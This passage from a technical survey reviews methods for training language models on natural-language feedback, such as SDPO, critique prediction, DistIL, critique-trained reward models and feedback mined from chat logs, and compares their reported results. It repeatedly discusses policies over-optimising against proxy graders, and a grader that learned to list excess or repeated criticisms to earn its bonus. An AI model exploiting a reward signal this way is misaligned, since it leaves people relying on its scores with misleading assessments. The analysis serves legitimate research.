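Since $p(v) \nabla \log p(v) = \nabla p(v)$, the last sum is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Applying the same identity to the first sum gives

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[A(v) \, \nabla \log p(v)\big]$$

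The right-hand side, with the sign reversed, is the standard policy gradient. Reinforcement learning would draw a token from the student and make it more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. On average, this update matches a gradient step that reduces the KL loss. In the example, the loss is $0.9 \times 1.50 - 0.1 \times 2.08 \approx 1.15$, which is the average advantage with its sign reversed.

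Summing over the candidate tokens gives the same gradient on average as sampling one, with less noise. SDPO calculates the sum for the student's 100 most probable tokens and groups the rest together. For stability, the experiments use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence based on KL, and limit how fast the teacher changes. Without that limit, training on programming problems eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its initial weights and 49.3% with one whose weights slowly followed the student's.

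### Fewer attempts on programming problems

SDPO's best-known result comes from 131 contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback was error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program if the student had written one in another attempt at the same problem. SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many programs. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, which resembles ILF, reached 42.7%.

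The text of the feedback accounts for only part of this lead. After 60 training steps, the student reached 39.9% with the error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with its own correct programs alone, and 48.3% with both. SDPO also did better than GRPO on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2% against 66.6% across two models. In those tests the feedback consisted only of correct attempts by the same model, with no comments.

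The better evidence that text feedback helps comes from problems the model almost never solves, where it initially has no correct attempt to learn from. On nine very hard problems, SDPO trained on one problem at a time, using the feedback on each failure, and found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling found one in 41.5% of runs, and keeping the feedback in a long conversation found one in 35.6%. The teacher's assessments were useful even though it initially solved almost none of these problems.

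SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. This fits the earlier finding that very small models gain little from comments. Mixing GRPO's and SDPO's advantages worked better than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly worse for the 8B model.

SDPO needs no reward for the answer, so researchers can also apply it to ordinary conversations, with the user's next message as the feedback.

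### Training the first attempt on the second

Song and colleagues (February 2026) use a reward as well as comments. In their setting, a model makes an attempt, reads a comment on it and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such conversations mainly improves the second attempt, but users want a good first one. Their two methods, which they call RL from Text Feedback, use the comment to improve the first attempt.

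In the self-distillation method, the model writes a first attempt $y_0$, a critic comments on it, and the model writes a second attempt $y_1$ with $y_0$ and the comment in its prompt. Training then changes the probability of $y_1$ under the original prompt $x$, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1) - b) \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the second attempt and $b$ is a baseline. If the reward is above the baseline, the model becomes more likely to write $y_1$ straight away.

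The choice of baseline matters a great deal. GRPO would use the average reward of the second attempts. If all of them succeed, or all fail, every reward equals this average and the update is exactly zero. With $N$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^N + (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 8 succeed is about 66%, and at 99% it rises to 92%. With this baseline, the more reliably the comments lead to a correct answer, the less often the model learns from them.

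Song and colleagues use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline instead. Suppose 2 of 8 first attempts are correct and all 8 second attempts are. Every second attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 over the first-turn average of 0.25, whereas a second-turn baseline would be 1 and make every advantage zero. The signal disappears only when the first attempts are all correct too, at which point the model can solve the problem without the comment.

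The formula above leaves out the importance weights, which would correct for the fact that the second attempts come from a model that has read the comment:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)}$$

where $c$ is the comment. These weights are too erratic to be useful. If each of 200 tokens is 10% less probable without the comment, the weight is $0.9^{200}$, or less than one billionth. Song and colleagues found training without the weights more stable and more accurate than two versions that limited their size. If every second attempt is correct, the unweighted method simply imitates them, with less force the better the first attempts already are.

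### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' second method trains the model to predict the critic's comment on an attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The additional loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

This is the idea behind Weston's forward prediction, here combined with a reward. The argument for why predicting criticism should also improve the answers is less obvious, and starts from how rarely the model succeeds early in training. If the untrained model succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ and failures earn no reward, only a fraction $\epsilon$ of its attempts contribute to the gradient.

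For any one component of the gradient, the average contribution of an attempt is then proportional to $\epsilon$, while its standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for one attempt and $\sqrt{n\epsilon}$ for the average of $n$ attempts, so the signal matches the noise after on the order of $1/\epsilon$ attempts. On one of the puzzles in the study, the untrained model succeeds 0.1% of the time, which means about 1,000 attempts. A comment on a failed attempt gives the model a whole sentence or paragraph to predict, so it can learn from the failed attempts too.

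Song and colleagues also prove that rewards can leave some of the model's internal representations almost untrained, even when an attempt succeeds, and that predicting comments can train them. The proof assumes a simplified model, a fixed collection of attempts, and comments varied enough to cover what the rewards miss. It shows how the method could help, but not how much.

### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

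The learner in the experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The scores below are for first attempts, without any comment. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a comment | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
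|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO problems | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
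| LitBench stories, 1 to 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains on two of the puzzles are very large. Access to comments alone doesn't explain them, because GRPO with two attempts had the same kind of comments. On Binary Matrix, that version of GRPO already reached 95.0%. The gains in mathematics are much smaller. An increase from 5.8% to 8.8% on AIME is about one more problem out of 30. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test problems resemble the training problems, and the resemblance is much closer for puzzles.

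To test whether the content of the comments mattered, the researchers replaced each comment with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the explanations helped. Imitating only the correct second attempts, as ILF does, did worse than even the version with the weaker second-turn baseline.

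The critic is almost 30 times the size of the learner and may put parts of the solution into its comments. None of the baselines trained the learner on the critic's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether comments from such a critic are more useful than its answers.

### Who would have to write the comments

No person wrote the feedback in any of these experiments. In SDPO's main experiments it came from a Python interpreter, a set of tests and the model's own correct attempts, and in Song and colleagues' experiments it came from another model. The reported reductions are in the number of answers generated, and any reduction in human effort is inferred from them.

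If a person's comments let a model reach the same accuracy with a quarter of the attempts, they save human time only when a comment takes less time than four pass/fail judgements. Scheurer and colleagues measured three minutes per comment, so a pass/fail judgement would have to take more than 45 seconds. For programs with tests, both kinds of feedback take almost no human time, and the saving is in computing power.

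### A better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that moving the student towards a better teacher improves the student. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that this can be false for a single training step. The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers, comparing a student after one small step on the reverse-KL loss with the same student after one step of DistIL, the paper's alternative.

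| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a reverse-KL step | Student after a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 13.1% | 14.0% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 5% | 52.1% | 54.5% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 45% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.391 | 0.413 |

The student gives the mediocre answer twelve times as much probability as the teacher does, so the reverse-KL step reduces it sharply. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, because the student already preferred it to the excellent one. The average reward falls even though the teacher's is higher. In general, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the student's expected reward by

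$$-\eta \, \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\Big(r(y), \, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\Big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The student improves only if the answers it overrates relative to the teacher tend to have low rewards.

DistIL minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_y \pi_T(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ up to a constant. An idealised step moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher, so the student's reward rises whenever the teacher's is higher. DistIL needs only samples from the teacher, not its probabilities, so a human expert could in principle be the teacher.

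The counterexample concerns individual steps. If the teacher in the table stayed fixed, enough reverse-KL steps would bring the student to the teacher's reward of 0.525. But in SDPO, the teacher is usually tied to the student's weights, so a student that gets worse can also make its teacher worse.

Agrawal and colleagues also object to treating the earlier tokens as fixed. An early choice can lead to a part of the answer where the student and teacher disagree strongly, but SDPO's gradient doesn't assign any of that later disagreement to the early choice. DistIL adds a term that does. The SDPO researchers tried a similar term and found no measurable gain, but DistIL did better on materials science questions with its term than without it.

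On four kinds of science questions, DistIL raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 76.1%, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for the better version of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, its lead over SDPO was smaller: DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. These results support the remedy, but they don't show how often reverse KL lowers the reward in practice.

### A comparison by the developers of a rival method

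*MulFeRL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested SDPO and critique prediction alongside its own method on mathematics and science. The method asks for a comment only if all eight attempts at a problem fail, because the model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO. The model then tries again with the comment in its prompt, for up to two further rounds. If only some of the new attempts succeed, training continues with GRPO; if all of them do, a contrastive loss favours them over the earlier failures.

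With comments from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as the learner, average accuracy on eight tests was 38.8% for SDPO and 39.1% for critique prediction. GRPO, which used no comments, reached 39.6%, and MulFeRL reached 46.3%. With the stronger Qwen3-4B, GRPO averaged 61.2%, and the other methods depended on who wrote the comments:

| Source of the comments | SDPO | Critique prediction | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
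| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| The untrained learner | 60.1% | 59.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 68.4% |

SDPO outperformed GRPO only with the best critic, and by 0.3 points. Developers of a rival method have less reason to tune their baselines well, so SDPO and critique prediction may be able to do better. Still, the small gains agree with Song and colleagues' own results in mathematics.

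MulFeRL's lead may not come entirely from the comments, because the method also generates more answers and uses more computation than GRPO. Removing the further rounds lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24% to 16%, but that removed both the comments and the extra attempts. A version that tried again without a comment would have separated their effects.

### The same problems in training and testing

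There is a more serious doubt about SDPO's result on programs. The original experiment trained and evaluated models on the same 131 problems, holding back half of each problem's tests during training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead split the problems into two halves, training on one and evaluating on the other. After 200 steps, SDPO had lowered accuracy on the unseen problems by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.5 for Qwen3-14B and 9.9 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, while GRPO had raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, respectively.

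The researchers reproduced SDPO's early lead on the training problems, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen models. The fourfold saving was therefore measured on problems the model had practised, at a point when GRPO was still improving. DistIL's programming test had the same design, so it doesn't show improvement on new problems either.

The science tests did use separate questions for training and evaluation, and SDPO kept some of its advantage on them. In the new experiments, SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first in biology, chemistry and physics, and it finished ahead in chemistry, with 77.7% against 68.9%. Averaged over the four sciences and tool use, the two methods finished about level. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

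Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's update with the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was 0.12 for GRPO and -0.17 for SDPO. For the other two models, SDPO's similarity was close to zero. These results agree with the argument that a better teacher doesn't guarantee a useful update.

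### When the teacher knows too much

A teacher that has seen the solution also writes more confidently than the student can justify. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" in a reasoning model's answers to 100 mathematics problems. When its prompt contained a full solution, the model used 9 of them per answer instead of 182, and its answers were about one-seventh as long.

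Imitating the confident answers made the model much less accurate. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on answers it had written unaided, and to 20.2% after training on answers it had written with a solution in the prompt. When SDPO's teacher had the full solution, accuracy on this test fell by about 40%. GRPO with a penalty on words of doubt also produced shorter and less accurate answers, which suggests that losing these words is part of the cause.

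The variety of the training problems mattered too. When trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. Its earlier success in chemistry was on a dataset with only six main types of problem, where a model can do well without reconsidering its approach.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) offers a related explanation, which is that the student lacks the solution to each problem at test time, so it can't reproduce any particular teacher and learns an average of them. *DemoPSD* (2026) warns that the student may pick up cues tied to the hidden information instead of reasoning that generalizes. It reports that having the student imitate the teacher less where the two disagree kept the student's answers more varied than SDPO did.

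In most of these failures the teacher saw a solution, which usually reveals more than a comment does. Kim and colleagues found that a shortened solution, with the reasoning removed, harmed the model less than the full one, but the model still ended up worse than it started. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that complete solutions transfer worst and that information at an intermediate level of abstraction appears to work best. One candidate for such information is a critique that repeats the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones.

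Comments raise a different problem. Finding an error can take reasoning, as earlier work cited in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) showed, but SDPO's teacher only assigns probabilities to an existing answer. The comment "Don't include n" points almost directly to the faulty token. Given the comment that a proof is circular, however, the teacher has to find the circular step without writing out any reasoning.

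## Turning expert comments into a reward model

A reward model built from a language model can write out its reasoning before it gives a score, which the teacher in SDPO cannot do. It also gets more use out of each comment, because once it has learned from comments what an expert looks for, it can score any number of new answers. The policy then trains on those scores, as in RLHF. The reward model is a cheaper but less reliable proxy for the expert, so the main danger is over-optimising the policy against it.

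### Stories and experiment plans

Ye and Benton tested this approach on two tasks that a program can't grade. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each task, the grader and the policy started as the same model.

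The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then scored it from 0 to 100. Its instructions for stories specified a preference for logical coherence and a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophising. Even so, Opus 4.1's scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

Training directly on the expert's scores served as the upper bound. Training against the grader without any expert comments recovered 8% of the performance gap for stories and 39% for plans, and usually led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps. The story policy was trained without the KL penalty that RLHF normally uses to limit over-optimisation, so a run with the penalty might have been a stronger baseline.

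Their method adds comments in a loop:

1. Train the policy against the grader until over-optimisation begins.
2. Stop and collect expert comments on the policy's current answers.
3. Update the grader with these comments.
4. Continue training the policy against the updated grader.

Experts have to comment on the policy's current stories because a grader based only on early stories has no information about the faults the policy develops later. It is also important to stop training before over-optimisation begins, because Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse.

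### Rewriting the grader's instructions

The update that takes the least compute changes only the grader's prompt. Opus reads ten answers, each with the expert's critique and the weak grader's assessment, then writes a rubric that lists criteria and how to award points for each. The rubric focuses on what makes one answer better than another, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt.

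For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics per update and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. They checked for over-optimisation every 50 training steps and wrote new rubrics if the expert's average score had fallen by more than one standard deviation.

With about 3,000 expert samples, this recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories. The run that set the ceiling used 50 times as many samples. Updates after the first brought little improvement. In later rounds, the grader scored almost every story near the maximum, which left the policy little to learn from.

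For plans, rubrics also recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer samples. But that is no better than the 39% the same grader reached without comments, so the comments did not save any samples there.

Putting five complete expert gradings in the prompt worked less well than a rubric. For stories, giving every topic its own example gradings recovered about 35% of the gap, but used around 5,000 expert samples. This did not help with plans. Optimising the policy's prompt instead of its weights recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for plans.

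### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's full grading text, including the critique and the score, and repeated this at fixed intervals with gradings of new answers. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples initially made the grader agree less with the expert, so they started each run with several thousand examples.

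| Task and budget | Gradings before training | Fresh gradings per update | Policy steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, the heavy budget used 3 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and the smaller budgets used up to 20 times fewer. For plans, the method closed the whole gap with 10 times fewer. It needed fewer expert samples because the grader did most of the scoring. Each step of story training used 64 stories, so 500 steps required about 32,000 scores, while an ultra-light update required 1,500 new expert gradings.

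The results at 100% allow a comparison at equal performance, but each sample here includes a critique, while direct training needs only a score. By the break-even condition, the heavy story budget saves expert time only if grading with a critique takes less than three times as long as scoring alone. For plans, the limit is ten times, which seems easy to meet when experts spend much of their time reading.

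A further experiment supports collecting fresh comments. Ye and Benton retrained the story policy from scratch against graders saved at different stages. The grader trained only on the untrained policy's stories did not recover the whole gap, but the graders from the next two rounds did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later graders maintained that agreement for longer as the policy changed. The later graders were also trained on more gradings in total, which may explain part of their advantage.

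*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a similar pattern for repeated rounds of preference learning with a simulated judge. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but improvements began to level off after the third. Restarting the policy from the base model was most robust, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

### What comments add to scores

To test whether the critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story grader to predict the expert's scores without them. It was given as much data as the heavy budget allowed, yet over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored its agreement with the expert on current stories, but the agreement quickly fell again. A grader trained on full gradings, including critiques, did far better with less than a sixth as much initial data.

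They also tried the reverse, using critiques without scores. The grader assessed each story with the expert's critique in its prompt and produced its own score. They discarded any assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to produce the rest from the story alone, a form of context distillation. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as did a version that also included the expert's score and copying the full gradings with the same amount of data. Experts might therefore be able to skip the scores.

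The failure of the scores is harder to interpret because the grader trained on them differed from the others in more than its training data. It also output a number without reasoning first, which may explain some of its weakness. A fairer control would let the grader reason and reward it only for matching the expert's score.

### Predicting whether a grader will help

Training a policy is expensive, so it would be useful to know in advance whether a grader will improve it. Let $R_{\text{exp}}(x, y)$ be the expert's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $J$ be the average of this score over the policy's answers. If a training step changes the probability of each answer by $\Delta\pi$, the average changes by

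$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y \mid x)\, R_{\text{exp}}(x, y)\Big]$$

The policy trains on the grader's scores, not the expert's. Write $A_{\text{pr}}$ for the grader's advantage, which is its score for an answer minus its average score for that prompt. Ye and Benton assume that a small step changes each answer's probability in proportion to this advantage:

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, \pi(y \mid x)\, A_{\text{pr}}(x, y)$$

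where $\eta$ is the step size. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A_{\text{pr}}(x, y)\, R_{\text{exp}}(x, y)\big]$$

Since $A_{\text{pr}}$ averages zero for each prompt, subtracting the expert's average for the prompt changes nothing. The expert's advantage $A_{\text{exp}}$ can therefore take the place of $R_{\text{exp}}$. Dividing by the standard deviations for each prompt gives the advantage correlation:

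$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}} A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}\right]$$

Suppose the policy writes four stories on a topic with equal probability:

| Story | Expert's score | Grader's score | Expert's advantage | Grader's advantage | Probability after a step with $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | -15 | -5 | 23.75% |
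| B | 40 | 60 | -5 | -15 | 21.25% |
| C | 50 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 26.25% |
| D | 60 | 90 | 15 | 15 | 28.75% |

The grader scores every story much too high and ranks A above B. The average product of the advantages is still 100, so the correlation is 0.8, and the step raises the expert's average score from 45 to 46. Only relative scores for the same prompt matter. A correlation across all prompts could be misleading, for example if the grader gave certain topics higher scores.

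In the experiments, rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies. However, a reliable estimate of the correlation requires about 1,000 expert samples, and the measure is useful only for comparing graders of the same kind. For example, prompts with example gradings could have a high correlation and still lead to over-optimisation sooner than rubrics did.

A positive correlation also doesn't guarantee improvement. In later rounds of the rubric experiment, the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was positive. A related estimate based on the gradients nearly always predicted an increase, even when the scores fell. Ye and Benton suggest this happens because incoherent, invented or overlong text can make quality collapse suddenly, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture.

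Rare answers could have this effect. Suppose one story in 1,000 is a rambling text that the grader scores at 95 and the expert at 10. A check of 800 stories contains fewer than one such text on average, so these texts barely affect the correlation. But each training step makes them more likely, and they may be common a few hundred steps later.

### Choosing which answers to comment on

To make better use of scarce expert time, Ye and Benton tested two ways of choosing the answers that might teach the grader most. One chose the answers whose scores varied most when the grader assessed them repeatedly, and the other chose those on which the grader's and the expert's advantages differed most. Neither made the updated grader agree better with the expert than random selection from about 100 answers did, at the start of training or later.

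The main reason seems to be random variation in the instructions Opus wrote. Two prompts based on the same answers differed more in their agreement with the expert than the selection methods did on average. Generating many rubrics and keeping the one that agrees best with the expert addresses this variation. It needs no additional expert samples because the same expert scores can test every rubric.

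Another drawback of selecting by disagreement is that the expert must first grade the whole pool. Some large disagreements may also reflect noise in the expert's scores. The experiment covers only updates to the prompt, which can hold five to ten full gradings, so careful selection might still help when fine-tuning on thousands of gradings.

### A model in the expert's place

Unlike Opus, a person can't write thousands of long critiques to the same standard. If 3,000 samples is a fiftieth of what the ceiling required, the ceiling took about 150,000, and a twentieth of that is 7,500. A person who spent ten minutes reading and criticising each story would need 1,250 hours. That is far less than direct training would need, but still more than a small group of busy experts could easily provide.

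The exact percentages are also uncertain, because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with the same data but different random seeds varied considerably. The difference between 35% and 39% for plans, for instance, may be due to chance. Both tasks involve texts of about 1,000 words, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or to work that takes days.

A deeper problem is that the expert is a much stronger model than the grader. By copying the expert's reasoning, the grader can learn to notice faults, such as a plot hole or a missing control group, as well as how much the expert minds them. The policy may therefore improve partly because the grader has become more skilled, and not only because it has learned the expert's preferences. A human expert's comments would also teach skill, but probably less, because people rarely write out all their reasoning.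 Using comments from a critic that has distinctive taste but is no more capable than the grader would help separate the two effects.

### Human critiques and preference labels

Studies with human critiques address some of these doubts. They use a grader that reads two answers, critiques both and chooses the better one. Developers usually train this grader with reinforcement learning and reward it only for choosing correctly. This is close to the control missing from Ye and Benton's study, because the grader reasons but learns only from outcomes.

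A grader choosing between two answers can often be right for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with those of human annotators. When the models chose the correct answer, their critiques failed to match the annotators' main arguments 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on choices alone rewards such critiques as much as sound ones.

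RM-NLHF gives the grader a bonus when it makes the correct choice and its critique shares the human's main arguments. Only about 36,000 of its 164,000 preference pairs had human critiques. For the rest, another network predicted the bonus. That network kept learning from the pairs with critiques as the grader changed.

With a seven-billion-parameter grader, the bonus raised accuracy from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3, and from 61.6% to 63.4% on average across seven tests. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method, but that leaves out one of the seven.) The effect on a policy was larger. After 100 training steps, the policy trained with this grader won 52.3% of comparisons against a policy trained with a label-only grader and lost 39.4%, although its answers were shorter.

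The bonus could itself be over-optimised. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the grader for covering as many of the human's points as possible, it learned to list too many criticisms. When they also penalised irrelevant points, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they had to add a check for repetition.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found that much depends on how the critique enters training. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. A helper model learned from the critiques to list one to five points that a good assessment of two given answers should make. Another marked each point as covered, missing or wrong in the grader's critique. With $m$ points covered, $u$ missing and $e$ wrong, the quality of the critique is

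$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique with one point of each kind scores 0.4. Without the wrong claim it would score 0.5, so leaving a claim out is better than making a wrong one. A correct choice earns a bonus proportional to $q$. If all eight attempts at a pair choose the wrong answer, the grader tries again with the marked points in its prompt as feedback on its own critique.

| Training of the grader | Qwen3-4B, average of seven tests | Gemma 3 12B, average of seven tests |
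|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison by the developers of a rival method, RM-NLHF gained almost nothing over labels alone, while EnGRICH gained about three points with both models. EnGRICH's accuracy also rose as human critiques increased from zero to 12,000 with the same 60,000 labels, so the critiques made the labels more useful. Some of the gain may still come from Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model that converted the human critiques into the points the helper learned from.

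Ye and Benton's most successful method was imitating an expert's gradings. In the second row of the table, however, imitating 12,000 human critiques made the Qwen grader worse and helped Gemma less than labels did. The tasks and training methods differ, but this is a reason to doubt that human comments could simply replace Opus's.

Model-written critiques can also help a reward model learn from human labels. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) added a critique to each answer in 5,000 human-labelled pairs as input to the reward model. With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B improved from 54.5% to 75.0% on code and reasoning questions. They estimate that when data are scarce, one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. But most critiques lowered accuracy when the starting model had already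 been trained on preferences, and every new answer needs a critique before the reward model can score it.

### Turning a comment into labels for single steps

A comment can also train a reward model without any critique for the grader to imitate. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, had 26 people comment on an agent that moves through a grid of 50 cells. The people could see the path it should take, but the agent could not. The grid also contained household objects, such as a clock, that a comment could refer to. Each round had four steps:

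1. The agent takes the ten-step path with the highest expected reward.
2. A person comments on it, for example that the first two steps are right and the agent should then go above the clock.
3. GPT-4o receives the comment, the path and the positions of the objects, and labels individual cells as good or bad.
4. The reward model updates its estimate for each labelled cell.

After $g$ good and $b$ bad labels, a cell's expected reward is

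$$\frac{0.5 + g}{1 + g + b}$$

A cell's score starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one good label, and returns to 0.5 if a bad label follows. A preference between two paths is much less precise, because it marks every cell found only on the preferred path as good and every cell found only on the other path as bad. A comment can also name a cell the agent has never visited.

When participants had instructions on how to phrase their comments, the agent followed the correct path exactly in 25.5% of runs after four comments, and in none after four preferences. The difference in average error was also statistically significant, though the test treated runs by the same person as independent. Comments averaged 17 words, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did not report how long writing one took compared with choosing a path, so the study shows that comments required fewer interactions but not necessarily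 less time.

The approach also worked in two more complex simulations. Ten comments increased a robot arm's reward by 40%, while ten preferences helped much less. On a Rubik's cube, ten comments were enough for the agent to produce an orange X on the front face. An agent trained on a hand-designed reward got only three of the five squares right, whereas a person could say which square was wrong.

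Without the instructions, comments produced no perfect paths and did no better overall than preferences. People told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, although it could see neither, or to return to an earlier attempt that GPT-4o had no record of. Two paragraphs of advice, such as describing positions relative to the furniture, prevented many of these misunderstandings, but ordinary chatbot users write without such advice.

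## Learning from what users say next

Chatbot users often comment on an answer unprompted. They repeat the question, point out a mistake or complain about the format, and the company running the service can store the conversation. Nobody has to pay for these comments, so the main cost shifts from annotation to finding them among the other messages and deciding which to trust.

### How often replies contain feedback

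Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them read the first 300 conversations with more than one turn. Leaving out offensive conversations and those not in English left 223, and 77 of these contained feedback, with 101 instances in all:

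| What the user does | Typical wording | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Praise is rare, probably because a correction can bring the user a better answer and thanks can't.

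To find feedback automatically, they gave the language model Mixtral-8x7B these five categories and asked it to quote each piece of feedback. It marked 134 passages in the hand-annotated conversations, and 58 of them (43%) matched the human annotation. These matches made up 58% of the feedback the annotator had found. Without the categories, the model marked 693 passages and none matched. On the whole collection, the method produced about 174,000 examples. If 43% of these were also correct, about 75,000 would count as feedback by the annotator's standard, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider many of the mismatches debatable.

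They then fine-tuned three base models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the untrained ones in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But almost any chat data will improve a base model that has never learned to hold a conversation, and choosing praised answers added little. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model won 78% of comparisons after training on praised answers and 75% after training on the same number of random ones. Further training that also used criticised answers raised the win rate to 79%.

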